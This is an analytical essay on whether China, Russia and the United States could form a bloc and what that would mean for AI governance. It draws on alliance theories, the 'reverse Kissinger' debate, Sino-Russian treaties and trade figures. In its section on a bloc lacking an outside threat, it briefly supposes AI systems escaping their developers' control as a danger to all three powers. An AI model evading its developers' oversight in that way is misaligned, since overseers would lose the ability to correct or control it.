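# Could China, Russia and the United States form a bloc? Great-power alignment in the 2020s and the governance of AI

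## The three powers, and what counts as a bloc

China, Russia and the United States are the three countries that international relations scholars most often class as great powers. For most of the past decade, China and Russia grew closer while their relations with the United States worsened. On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, China. It was the first meeting the leaders of the three countries had ever held, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from the historic summit between Trump, Xi and Putin* (2026). The meeting raised the question of whether the three could form a bloc.

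Whether the three powers could form a bloc matters for artificial intelligence as well as for war and trade. American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, and the two countries hold most of the specialised computing power those systems need. Other states would find it hard to ignore rules for advanced AI that both governments had agreed on, but if the two worked against each other, rules written elsewhere would not cover the most important systems.

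In *Mid-Decade Great Power Geostrategic Dynamics*, a chapter published by the US National Defense University's press, Lynch, Mankoff and Saunders say a great power must have unusual capabilities, be willing to use them beyond its own neighbourhood, and be seen by other states as having both. They find that only China, Russia and the United States fully qualify in the mid-2020s, and judge that India does not and probably will not by 2030.

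### Alignment, alliance, bloc and their relatives

*Alignment*, the widest term, means a pattern of cooperation between states on security or trade, with or without a treaty. After Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972, the United States and China aligned against the Soviet Union without promising to defend each other. In the 1980s they jointly ran listening posts in western China that tracked Soviet missile tests. An *alliance* adds a formal promise of military help. NATO's founding treaty of 1949 commits members to treat an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, though each member decides what help to send.

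A *bloc* is a group of states that coordinates policy towards outsiders and accepts losses to keep doing so. The Western states of the Cold War were one, and their trade policy is good evidence of this. From 1950 to 1994, their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) kept common lists of arms, machine tools and electronics that members agreed not to sell freely to the Soviet Union and its partners. Western firms lost business as a result.

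In a *concert of powers*, great powers consult regularly but remain rivals and have no common policy towards outsiders. The name comes from the Concert of Europe. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, joined soon afterwards by France, met from time to time to settle disputes before they turned into wars. They still disagreed. Britain, for example, refused to support the continental monarchies when they wanted to send troops against revolutions in Italy and Spain in the early 1820s.

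The other two terms concern what great powers do to weaker states. In a *condominium*, a few great powers jointly make rules that bind states which had no say. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, mostly European governments agreed on how a state could claim land on the African coast, and no African ruler took part. A *sphere of influence* is a region in which other great powers accept one power's dominance. In 1907 Britain and Russia divided Persia, now Iran, into a Russian zone in the north, a British zone in the south-east and a neutral strip in between, without consulting the Persian government.

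Leaders need little trust in one another to divide up regions or to settle a matter without consulting smaller states, so three leaders who do either have not formed a bloc by that alone. The distinction may matter a good deal. Lynch and colleagues expect great-power confrontation up to 2030 to depend less on international rules and more on where the spheres of influence lie.

### A test for a bloc

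Journalists and politicians use "bloc" loosely, so any answer to the question depends on a working definition. A group of states counts as a bloc only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its members have a common policy towards outsiders.
2. They bear costs to keep that policy, such as lost trade, higher military spending or the anger of an old partner.
3. Their commitments survive a quarrel among them or a change of leader.

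CoCom's members met all of them. In 1982 the Reagan administration penalised European firms that were supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and several European governments told the firms to deliver anyway. Despite this bitter dispute, the common lists stayed in force, and the committee outlasted Reagan's presidency by five years. China and the Soviet Union are the opposite case. They signed a treaty of mutual assistance in 1950, fell out within about a decade, and fought on their shared border in 1969 while the treaty was still formally in force.

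The definition requires costs because joint statements are easy to issue. Putin himself said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration the leaders issued in Shenzhen, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The definition requires durability because the relevant investments, such as chip factories, take years, and a company will hesitate to plan around a policy that one election could reverse. The three political systems also differ sharply in how long a leader can stay in office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, whereas China abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and Russia's 2020 constitutional changes allow Putin to stay until 2036.

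Under this test, states that act together on a single subject but fight over everything else are not a bloc. In 1967, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. They shared an interest in the treaty but remained enemies. Failure to form a bloc would therefore not rule out common rules on AI, but those rules would have to rest on something other than general solidarity.

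### The three powers in figures

The three powers are very unequal, and their order changes with the measure. The GDP figures below are International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections from October 2025, as given in Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*. The military spending figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The warhead counts come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists that now covers 2026.

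The last two rows are much rougher. The manufacturing shares are rounded World Bank figures for 2023. The shares of AI computing power come from a count of known AI supercomputers that Epoch AI, a research institute, made in early 2025. The count included only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers.

| Measure | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2026 (projected) | $31.8 trillion | $20.7 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
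| Military spending, 2025 | $954 billion | $336 billion (estimate) | $190 billion (estimate) |
| Military spending as a share of GDP, 2025 | 3.1% | 1.7% (estimate) | 7.5% (estimate) |
| Nuclear warheads in the military stockpile, 2026 (estimates) | 3,700 | 620 | 4,400 |
| All warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement, 2026 (estimates) | 5,042 | 620 | 5,420 |
| Share of world manufacturing, 2023 | about 17% | just under 30% | under 2% |
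| Share of AI computing power, early 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | negligible |

Together the three account for about 45% of the projected world economy and slightly more than half of world military spending. At market exchange rates, US GDP in 2026 is projected to be $11.2 trillion larger than China's, but adjusted for what money buys in each country, China's is $11.7 trillion larger, according to StatisticsTimes' *Projected GDP Ranking* (2026). Market rates are a better guide to a country's ability to buy imported chips, while adjusted figures are a better guide to what it can produce at home.

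The gap between American and Chinese military spending is narrowing. SIPRI calculates that the United States spent 2.8 times as much as China in 2025, down from 3.2 times in 2024. Chinese spending rose by 7.4% in real terms, and American spending fell by 7.5%. The American decrease came mainly from a sharp cut in military aid to other countries, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor, so it is weak evidence that American forces are shrinking. Russia's budget is under far more strain, with the military taking 20% of government spending in 2025, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for the country.

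The warhead numbers are estimates too, and official data have become scarcer. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, ending the declarations made under it. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts Russia's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, while the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that it was about 4,600. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other country's, but even if it passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would be only about a quarter the size of Russia's or America's (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

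Russia is therefore a great power chiefly because of its weapons and its readiness to use force. It has the largest nuclear stockpile and the third-largest military budget, but its economy ranks ninth in the world and it has almost none of the computing power that advanced AI depends on. For AI, the relationship between China and the United States matters most.

### Relations from 2014 to 2024

In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine and sent forces into the east of the country. Western governments imposed sanctions, and Russia began to rely more on China. American policy towards China hardened separately. In December 2017 the first Trump administration published a National Security Strategy that abandoned the earlier premise of engagement with all nations and described an era of competition between great powers. Tariffs on Chinese goods followed in 2018. Joe Biden's administration agreed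 with this assessment in 2021 but preferred to compete alongside allies. It still hoped to work with China on climate, health and nuclear arms control, and with Russia on limiting Iran's nuclear programme. A meeting of senior American and Chinese officials in Alaska in March 2021 hardened relations, and by the end of that year Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended nearly all cooperation between Moscow and Washington. NATO countries had given Ukraine more than $55 billion in military aid by autumn 2024, according to Lynch and colleagues, and Finland and Sweden gave up their neutrality to join the alliance. New sanctions made Russia more dependent on China. The American strategy of October 2022 was to "out-compete" China and constrain Russia at the same time. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act that year to build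 up American chip-making, and the government strengthened its security ties with Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and others in Asia. Xi said in 2023 that Western countries were containing, encircling and suppressing China. The American gains were limited because Asian partners still depended on trade with China and European governments disagreed about how far to reduce theirs. At the end of 2024 the United States was at odds with both China and Russia, which were closer to each other than at the start of the decade.

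### Why governments can influence AI at all

Much AI research is published, and no government can make it secret again. The most capable systems, known as frontier AI, also need hardware that few firms make and that takes up a lot of space.

A chip is a small piece of silicon with billions of tiny electronic switches. The main chip in a laptop handles a few complicated jobs in quick succession, while an AI chip does an enormous number of simple multiplications at the same time. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. "Compute" is the usual shorthand for computing power.

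An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, stored in a file. Training is how those numbers are found. A computer predicts the next word in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for a large part of everything people have written online. Running the model means using the finished numbers to answer questions. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training takes, but hundreds of millions of people ask questions every week, so companies need large stocks of chips for running models as well as for training them.

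A developer needs many chips to finish a large training run in a useful time. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations to the government. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, a plausible rate for a good AI chip of that period, a cluster of 100,000 chips finishes a run of 10²⁶ calculations in about 23 days. With 1,000 chips, the same run takes more than six years, by which time the result is commercially worthless.

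Chips of this quality depend on a few firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced designs, and it prints the finest circuit patterns with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. A government with authority over any of these firms can therefore slow down a foreign buyer by refusing an export licence.

Data centres are also hard to hide. A widely used Nvidia chip draws 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its supporting equipment and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. It needs a grid connection or its own power plant, plus cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Analysts already estimate nuclear arsenals largely from outside observation, and a warhead is much easier to hide than a building of this size.

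This influence is real but limited. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer chips, so a limit that is effective this year may not be in three years. A company can split a training run across several smaller sites, though less efficiently. A trained model is a file that a thief or a customer can copy, and one copy may need only a handful of chips to run. A data centre training a dangerous system looks the same from above as one streaming films.

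## How three powers choose sides

A government that controls the supply of chips can share or withhold them, and its choice depends largely on which countries it considers partners. Scholars have tried for decades to explain how countries choose partners, and four of their theories apply to China, Russia and the United States. The four do not all lead to the same conclusion.

### Power and threat

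Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states have to see to their own survival because there is no world government to protect them. If another state becomes much stronger, a weaker one can build up its own forces, which Waltz called internal balancing, or ally with others, which he called external balancing. It can also join the stronger state, which scholars call bandwagoning, but this is risky because it then depends on the goodwill of the state most able to harm it. Waltz expected that states free to choose would usually join the weaker side, and he gave ideology little weight.

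If Waltz is right, China and Russia should stand together while the United States is the strongest power, which is roughly what they did between 2014 and 2024. If China clearly overtook the United States, Russia should move towards Washington. His theory does not predict when this would happen, partly because the United States has the larger GDP at market exchange rates and China has the larger GDP at purchasing power parity. A three-way bloc does not fit the theory whichever country is strongest, because the other two would have to side with that country.

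Stephen Walt, a former student of Waltz, saw that the Cold War did not fit this picture, because Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States although it was the stronger superpower. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) he argued that states balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful. He listed four sources of threat: total resources, nearness, the ability to attack, and apparent intentions. Western Europe had more to fear from the Soviet Union, which had tank divisions in the middle of Germany, than from the United States, whose troops had come from across an ocean at their hosts' invitation.

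Walt's first three sources of threat make China look dangerous to Russia. China's economy is about eight times as large as Russia's, its army is modernising, and the two countries share a land border of more than 4,000 kilometres. But Russian leaders see hostile intentions in Washington and not in Beijing, and Chinese leaders draw the same conclusion from American bases in Japan and South Korea. The United States has the harder choice, because China has far more resources but Russia has invaded a neighbour of America's allies.

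Because intentions can change faster than armies, Walt's theory allows for a sudden realignment. A friendlier president in Washington could loosen the tie between China and Russia before any change in military strength. But intentions are much easier to identify after states have chosen sides, so the theory explains past alliances better than it forecasts new ones.

### The strategic triangle

Waltz and Walt wrote about any number of states. In *The Strategic Triangle*, Dittmer (1981) wrote about three, with the United States, the Soviet Union and China in mind. He described three patterns their relations could take, and later listed four in *Japan, China and the American Pivot* (2014).

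| Pattern | Relations within the triangle | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit veto | All three pairs are hostile | The United States, the Soviet Union and China in the late 1960s |
| Stable marriage | Two "spouses" are friendly, and both are hostile to a "pariah" | China and the Soviet Union against the United States in the early 1950s |
| Romantic triangle | A "pivot" has better relations with two "wings" than they have with each other | The United States as pivot in the 1970s |
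| Ménage à trois | All three pairs are friendly | The wartime coalition of 1942–45 against Germany and Japan |

Three states form a triangle in Dittmer's sense only if all three are free to manoeuvre, each pair's relations depend on the third state, and a change of side by any one of them would seriously shift the balance. Russia easily meets the last condition in nuclear weapons but not in AI computing power, where its share is negligible. In computing power, the triangle is therefore close to a two-way contest between China and the United States.

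Dittmer ranked the positions a state can hold, from best to worst, as pivot, spouse, partner in a ménage, and pariah. For the triangle as a whole, he ranked the ménage first. The rankings differ because he assumed that a state judges its position partly by how badly the others are doing, so a spouse that lets the pariah into a friendly trio drops a rank. Dittmer called the ménage unstable and short-lived, and his ranking helps explain why, since each of the three could do better by pairing off or becoming the pivot.

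In Dittmer's model, China and Russia were the spouses and the United States was the pariah at the end of 2024. Washington had the most to gain from almost any change, while Moscow and Beijing already held the second-best position and would want substantial concessions for leaving it. Dittmer expected that when one state's capabilities grow faster than the others', both of the others will be tempted to court it, each hoping to keep the other from allying with it. If China keeps rising, his model therefore predicts that Washington and Moscow will compete for Beijing's favour, whereas Waltz's theory predicts that they will unite against it.

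The model treats every relationship as simply good or bad, and it leaves out domestic politics, as Dittmer acknowledged. A president whose legislature distrusts Russia, for example, has fewer options than the model implies.

### Caplow's triads, with numbers

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory of coalitions in small groups of people. He tried to predict, from relative strength alone, which two members of a trio would combine. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) put the theory into mathematical form and listed Caplow's assumptions. A stronger member can control a weaker one and wants to. Each member prefers control over two others to control over one, and control over one to none. A pair's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. A strong member cannot force a weak one into a bad partnership, because the attempt would drive the other two together.

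Suppose that A has a strength of 4, B of 3 and C of 2.

- If A joins B, they have 7 against C's 2. A controls both others, and B controls only C.
- If A joins C, they have 6 against B's 3. A controls both others, and C controls only B.
- If B joins C, they have 5 against A's 4. B controls both others, and C controls only A.

B will turn A down, because a partnership with C gives B control over two members instead of one. C gets control over one member whichever partner it chooses, so it could join either. Caplow therefore predicted that C would pair with A or with B, which makes C, the weakest member, the only one certain to be on the winning side.

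W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested Caplow's theory in 1957 with groups of three playing a board game. On each roll of a die, every player moved forward by the number shown multiplied by their assigned strength. Any two players could combine their strengths and split the prize. When players A, B and C had strengths of 4, 3 and 2, B and C teamed up in 59 of 90 games, A and C in 20, and A and B in 9. The two weaker players joined forces more often than Caplow's theory predicted.

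A different result follows when A is stronger than B and C together. The weaker two would still lose if they combined, and A has no need of help, so Caplow predicted no coalition at all. Applied to the figures for the three powers, his rule gives these predictions:

| Measure | Strongest power | Other two combined | Predicted coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending, 2025 | United States, $954 billion | $526 billion | None |
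| Share of world manufacturing, 2023 | China, just under 30% | Under 19% | None |
| Share of AI computing power, early 2025 | United States, about 75% | About 15% | None |
| Warheads in the military stockpile, 2026 | Russia, 4,400 | 4,320 | None, by 80 warheads |
| All warheads, 2026 | Russia, 5,420 | 5,662 | China with Russia, or China with the United States |

The first three measures give the same prediction, although the dominant power is the United States in the first and third and China in the second. The prediction based on military spending is less solid, because a dollar buys more soldiers and shells in China and Russia than in the United States. If it bought slightly more than 1.8 times as much there, the two countries' combined military spending would exceed America's in real terms. The triad would then resemble the 4-3-2 case, with Russia as the weakest member and both of the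 others seeking it as a partner. Caplow's two predicted coalitions would be China with Russia, which already exists, and the United States with Russia, which some people in Washington want.

Russia manufactures too little to change the balance between China and the United States. Even with Russia, the United States could match China only by adding partners with a combined share of more than 11% of world manufacturing output, such as Japan and Germany. In AI computing power, the American lead is so wide that China and Russia could not close it by pooling their chips.

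The comparison is closest for warheads, where the margin of 80 is smaller than the gap between the published estimates of Russia's stockpile. If China's stockpile reached 1,000 and the other two stayed where they are, the United States and China together would have more warheads than Russia by either estimate. The United States and Russia would then both want China as a partner.

Caplow's rule clearly misses something, because China and Russia cooperate even though the rule, applied to unadjusted military spending, gives them no reason to. One explanation is that unadjusted figures ignore differences in prices between countries. Another is that states often want less than control. Two weaker states can increase the losses anyone attacking either of them would suffer, even if together they cannot outmatch the strongest state. Vinacke and Arkoff's players did not follow the rule strictly either.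 When the players' strengths were 4, 2 and 1, coalitions were pointless because the strongest player outmatched the other two combined, but players still formed pairs in 30 of 90 games.

### Why a stronger partner's promise is hard to believe

Once two players in the board game had agreed to combine, the rules made their alliance permanent for that game, but nobody enforces agreements between great powers. A government can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it when circumstances change, and its partner knows this from the start. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out the standard version of it.

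The problem is worst when the partners are unequal and the weaker one has to deliver first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Russia's partnership with China is worth 10 a year to Moscow, and Washington offers terms worth 15 for abandoning Beijing. If Washington later breaks its word, Russia has already alienated China and is left with 3. If *p* is the probability that Washington keeps its promise, Moscow gains on average by accepting only if 15*p* + 3(1 − *p*) is greater than 10, so *p* must be above 7/12, or about 58%. Even an offer worth 50% more than the existing partnership is therefore not enough if Moscow sees only an even chance that Washington will keep its promise. Trump's successor could restore sanctions far more quickly than Russia could repair its relations with China.

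This problem has partial remedies. The stronger side can make its concessions first, or the two can trade concessions in small steps so that neither gives up much more than the other at any point. The weaker side can keep its old partner while it tests the new one, but this defeats the purpose of an offer meant to separate it from the old one.

History gives weaker partners reason for caution. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev went back on a promise to give China nuclear weapons. The United States ended its defence treaty with the government in Taiwan after formally recognising the government in Beijing in 1979, because Beijing had become more useful.

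### The opening to China, 1971–72

The split between China and the Soviet Union came first. Their 1950 treaty had brought China a large Soviet loan and nearly 10,000 technical experts, and Chinese leaders had adopted the Soviet economic model wholesale, according to Dittmer. After Joseph Stalin's death in 1953, Mao Zedong grew impatient with Soviet leadership. He thought Khrushchev was too keen on peace with the United States, and he took the Soviets' broken promise on nuclear weapons as a refusal to let China become an equal. Khrushchev withdrew the experts in 1960. The two communist parties attacked each other in public, and in 1964 China tested a bomb of its own.

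In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao Island, which Russians call Damansky, in a border river. Soviet officials then hinted that they might launch a preemptive attack on China, possibly with nuclear weapons. According to the scholar Coral Bell, quoted by Dittmer, they apparently sounded out the United States through military attachés, and American officials rebuffed them and told Beijing. Richard Nixon had been president for only a few weeks when the fighting began. As The Dispatch points out, he and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, exploited a quarrel that already existed.

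Nixon and Kissinger feared that the United States was losing the nuclear arms race, and they wanted to get out of the war in Vietnam, where China was supplying North Vietnam. In April 1971 China invited the American table tennis team to visit. In July Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing, and within days Nixon announced on television that he would visit China. That October the United Nations gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. The United States had argued that Taiwan should keep a seat too, but Kissinger was in Beijing on the day of the vote, and few delegates took the American position very seriously.

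Nixon spent a week in China in February 1972. The joint statement at the end of the visit, the Shanghai Communiqué, listed the two sides' disagreements. It also declared that neither side wanted any country to dominate the Asia-Pacific region, and everybody understood this to be aimed at the Soviet Union. The United States said its ultimate aim was to withdraw its forces from Taiwan.

Three months later Nixon was in Moscow, where he and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreement limiting long-range nuclear missiles, known as SALT I, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. This was an example of Dittmer's romantic triangle. *A new strategic triangle*, by Hallenberg and Karlsson, quotes Kissinger's explanation that the Sino-Soviet quarrel helped the United States most if it "maintained closer relations with each side than they did with each other". China cut its aid to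 North Vietnam, and both communist powers had reason to worry that the other would get a better deal from Washington.

In the invented numbers above, China's relationship with Moscow in 1969 would be worth less than zero instead of 10, because Chinese leaders feared a Soviet invasion. Even a broken American promise would have left them no worse off, so Mao could accept Nixon's friendship without trusting it much.

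### Reversing Kissinger

The "reverse Kissinger", or "reverse Nixon", would repeat this manoeuvre with the roles of Russia and China swapped. Washington would improve relations with Moscow, the weaker of its two rivals, to isolate Beijing. *Geopolitical fantasists* (Clarke, 2025) reports that the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said in early 2025 that it was not a good outcome for Russia to be China's junior partner permanently. The strategist Edward Luttwak described Trump's approach to Putin as a reverse Nixon, according to The American Spectator's *Nixon–Mao, Trump–Putin, and Triangular Diplomacy*.

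Much of the best case for the proposal comes from the theories above. China is the only country that could displace the United States, so on Waltz's logic Russia should eventually want a counterweight to its neighbour. The United States has the worst position in Dittmer's ranking, so it loses little by trying to leave it. The policy could also help without ending the partnership between Russia and China, and Rubio himself doubted that the United States could fully separate the two. If Russia had other options, it might be less willing to share its best military technology with China, such as submarine and nuclear weapons designs. Goldstein (2025), in *Why Trump probably can't pull off a 'reverse Nixon'*, counts this as a reason for better relations with Moscow, although he expects the attempt to split Russia from China to fail.

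Some on the American right reject the "reverse Nixon" label. According to the Heritage Foundation's *No, Trump Is Not Attempting a “Reverse Nixon”*, the administration knows that America's adversaries are harder to divide now than they were in the Cold War.

Most objections begin with the lack of a quarrel between China and Russia today. Clarke, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists three conditions that made the American opening to China possible in 1972: open military confrontation between the two communist powers, China's isolation during the Cultural Revolution, and America's wish to leave Vietnam. None of these exists today. Putin and Xi both regard the United States as the main obstacle to their control at home and their ambitions abroad. Goldstein points to China's purchases of Russian energy and its supply of parts to Russia's arms industry, ties that a few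 friendly meetings in Washington are unlikely to undo.

Another difficulty is the concessions a deal would require. Two academics made this case in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and summarised it for King's College London in 2025. Mao gave up exporting revolution and Nixon sidelined Taiwan, but the academics saw no sign that Putin would compromise on Ukraine. They argued that the only thing Washington could offer him in return for dropping China was a sphere of influence in Europe. That would betray American allies and might push European governments towards Beijing, leaving the United States more isolated than before. The objection is strong because it holds even if Putin were tempted by the offer.

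In *Criticism of the 'Reverse Kissinger'* (2025), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Oleksandr Danylyuk argues that the original manoeuvre failed too. After Washington recognised Beijing in 1979, relations between China and the Soviet Union improved, and by 1989 the two had settled their quarrel. He also claims that American overtures to Russia in 2025 drew Moscow and Beijing closer together.

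His facts about the 1980s are stronger than his interpretation of them. The reconciliation took a decade and came after Moscow had withdrawn its forces from Afghanistan and begun to meet China's other demands. Dittmer accepts that the American opening eventually helped the two make peace by giving Beijing the confidence to negotiate, but he counts this as a success. The evidence from 2025 is also ambiguous, because Washington was then imposing heavy tariffs on China, which gave Beijing another reason to stay close to Russia.

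### Easing tension with both

*Reverse Kissinger?* (Goldstein, 2025) proposes an alternative, a "double Kissinger", in which Washington improves relations with Moscow and Beijing at once. Goldstein directs the Asia programme at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy. He argues that this approach is closer to Nixon's, since Nixon visited Moscow soon after Beijing. In his view, China and Russia have a "quasi-alliance", with military exercises but no joint command. Moscow would like a formal alliance, but Beijing holds back for fear of a new cold war. If Washington openly tried to contain China, Beijing might stop holding back.

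The proposal avoids some of the difficulties of the reverse Kissinger. Putin and Xi can each accept better relations with Washington without losing the other as a partner, so the commitment problem shrinks. The Shenzhen summit of November 2026, where Trump met both leaders, resembles Goldstein's idea more than Rubio's.

In 1972 Nixon could play China and the Soviet Union off against each other because they were enemies. China and Russia are now on good terms, so if the United States became friendly with both, the result would be what Dittmer calls a ménage à trois rather than a romantic triangle. Washington would gain some calm and perhaps arms control, but it would get no leverage from rivalry between the other two. Dittmer also thought this pattern was the least likely to last.

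### A bloc with nobody to oppose

The lack of a common threat is a deeper obstacle to a three-way bloc than mutual suspicion. Waltz and Walt argue that states accept the burdens of partnership because they fear an outside threat. China, Russia and the United States hold so much of the world's military power that no outside state or likely combination of states could endanger all three. They last fought on the same side in the Second World War. Within about five years of Germany's and Japan's defeat, the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, and American and Chinese soldiers were fighting each other in Korea.

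Coalition theory leads to the same conclusion. William Gamson, another sociologist, assumed in 1961 that partners would divide the winnings in proportion to what each contributed. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, B and C get 60% and 40% of the prize by combining against A, but only 33% and 22% if all three join, so they have no reason to let A in. In Vinacke and Arkoff's 540 games, all three players united only twice, both times when their strengths were equal.

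One possible reward for a three-way bloc is rule over smaller states. Prospect's *The flaw in Trump's genius China strategy* describes a much-discussed version, in which China gets the Pacific, Russia gets Europe and the United States gets the Americas. Putin has long called for such a division, but China may not want it. Danylyuk argues that Beijing gains more from selling to the whole world than it would from a private region, and Europe buys far more from China than Russia does. The three would also have to agree on boundaries, and the governments inside the zones would resist. Even if the division succeeded, it would not in itself make the three a bloc.

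The three governments also share a dislike of international courts. None of them belongs to the International Criminal Court, which issued an arrest warrant for Putin in March 2023. The Trump administration sanctioned court officials in 2025, and China rejected a 2016 tribunal ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. This shared dislike could lead to joint statements and coordinated votes at the United Nations, but it gives the three little reason to form a bloc. Each can already ignore a court on its own with few consequences, and each has welcomed rulings against the others when they were useful.

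Uncontrolled AI is the most interesting candidate for the missing outside threat. AI systems that escaped their developers' control, or helped terrorists make weapons, could harm all three countries regardless of distance or friendship. Dittmer ranks the positions on the assumption that states care about doing better than one another. If leaders feared a loss that would hurt all three countries, each would find the friendly trio more attractive.

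But this threat would come mostly from inside the group, because American and Chinese companies build the AI systems in question. Each government would have to restrain its own firms while trusting the other to do the same. Because the United States has far more AI computing power, American officials may see a joint limit as giving up a lead, and Chinese officials may see it as locking in their disadvantage. Russia would add little beyond its nuclear weapons and its vote in the Security Council. All three governments would also have to come to fear the threat at about the same time.

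Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent. The ABM Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, rested on a single shared interest. It stayed in force for thirty years, through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the collapse of détente, without making the two countries partners against anyone else.

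## What binds Russia and China together, and what limits the bond

Washington's chances of drawing Russia away from China depend on what holds the two together. Since 2001 their leaders have signed a treaty and many joint statements, but neither country has promised in any of them to fight for the other. Trade is a stronger tie than these documents, at least for Russia.

### What the two governments have promised

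Putin and Jiang Zemin, then China's president, signed the *Treaty of Good-Neighborliness and Friendly Cooperation* (English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2001) in Moscow on 16 July 2001. The two countries agreed not to use force or economic pressure against each other, not to be the first to use nuclear weapons against each other, and not to aim strategic missiles at each other. Russia accepted that Taiwan is part of China. Both countries declared that they had no territorial claims on each other, a sensitive point after their border fighting in 1969.

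Article 9 covers threats from outside. If either country believes it faces aggression, the two must "immediately hold contacts and consultations". They have no duty to send troops, weapons or money. Both governments know how to write a stronger promise, because each has made one elsewhere:

| Treaty | Duty when another state attacks one of the parties |
|---|---|
| China and the Soviet Union, 1950 (lapsed in 1980) | Military and other help by all available means, if the attacker is Japan or a state allied with it |
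| China and North Korea, 1961 | Military and other help by all available means |
| China and Russia, 2001 | Contacts and consultations |
| Russia and North Korea, 2024 | Military and other help by all available means |

Article 8 matters more for the idea of a reverse Kissinger, because it forbids either country to join an alliance or bloc that compromises the other's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity. Russia would break it by joining an American effort to contain China. The treaty renews automatically every five years unless one side gives written notice a year in advance. Xi and Putin agreed in May 2026 to extend it, so Russia could not leave lawfully until the early 2030s.

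On 4 February 2022, twenty days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Xi and Putin issued a joint statement declaring that their friendship had "no limits" and no forbidden areas of cooperation, and that their relationship was superior to the alliances of the Cold War, according to Inquirer's *Russia and China proclaim 'no limits' partnership to stand up to U.S* (2022). The statement created no legal obligations. China sent no troops to Ukraine, and in April 2023 Fu Cong, its ambassador to the European Union, dismissed "no limits" as rhetoric.

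Later statements are more specific about the United States but no more binding. In Moscow on 8 May 2025, Xi and Putin criticised American plans for a missile shield in a statement on nuclear weapons and missile defence, which their envoys to the chemical weapons watchdog then sent to its head (Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation to the OPCW, 2025). In Beijing on 20 May 2026, the leaders described their relationship as one of "non-alliance, non-confrontation" and not directed against any third country, according to the English version of Xinhua's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2026). The full Chinese text, in HK01's *China–Russia Joint Statement* (2026), includes promises to expand military exercises and patrols and to cooperate on AI, among many other industries. The two prime ministers repeated the no-alliance formula in October,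 according to Xinhua's *Joint communiqué of the 31st regular meeting of the Chinese and Russian prime ministers* (2026).

Some analysts give these disclaimers little weight. Bogusz and Rodkiewicz (2026), in *No change in course*, a commentary for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, call the relationship a de facto alliance. They point out that in May 2026 China endorsed Russia's proposal to keep to the limits of the expired New START treaty and, for the first time, publicly backed key parts of Russia's hostile policy towards Europe. They also interpret China's support for Russia's "territorial integrity" as thinly veiled acceptance of its annexations in Ukraine. But China promised the same support in Article 4 of the 2001 treaty, long before the annexations, which weakens this last argument.

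Russia and China take a common line towards Washington but have shown much less willingness to make sacrifices for it. Bogusz and Rodkiewicz themselves write that Beijing calls itself neutral to avoid sharing the burden of Russia's war.

### Ten times more dependent

PISM's *A Strategic Partnership with Borders*, a Polish study of joint Russian-Chinese documents, found that they mention China by name more often than Russia. It took this as a sign of China's predominance, though trade figures are better evidence.

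Trade between the two countries reached $242.5 billion in the first ten months of 2026, up 32.1% on the same period of 2025, according to Chinese customs data in Vesti's *Trade between Russia and China rose 32.1% in January–October* (2026). Russia sold goods worth $133.2 billion and bought goods worth $109.3 billion. Russia's total trade comes from Interfax's *Russia's trade surplus for January–September grew 13.2%* (2026), and China's from Kommersant's *China's imports rose 29% in ten months* (2026). The shares are:

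- **Russia, January to September 2026:** about $215 billion of $576 billion, or 37%.
- **China, January to October 2026:** about $242 billion of $6.5 trillion, or 3.7%.

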